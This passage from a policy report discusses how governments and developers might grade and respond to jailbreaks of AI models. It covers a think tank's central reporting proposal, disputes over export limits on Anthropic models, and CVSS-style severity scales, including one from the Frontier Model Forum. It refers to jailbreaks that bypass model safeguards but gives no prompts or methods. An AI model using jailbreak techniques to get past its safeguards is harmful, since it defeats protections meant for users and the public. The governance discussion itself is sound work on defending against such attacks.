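CNAS, a Washington think tank, still wants the government to take a larger role, but through a regular process (CNAS, 2026). It recommends that the government collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet developers every month to track whether attacks or defences were improving faster. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler has described the restrictions on Anthropic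 as a step towards objective standards across the government. Published standards would have helped in June, when Anthropic learned of the government's concern only hours before the order.

An independent tester could have checked some of the facts disputed in June by running Amazon's requests on weaker models, as Anthropic did, and then trying the technique on harder code. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could run such tests in future cases without publishing the prompts. But it could not decide how much risk a government should accept. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Under that standard, any successful jailbreak, whatever its severity grade, would justify withdrawing a model.

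Supporters of a common scale often compare it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem can't be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to deal with first. The security industry took two decades to learn this with software flaws.

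In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the system rates a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose criteria that suit its own model, but the developers would still be setting the rules for grading their own models' failures.
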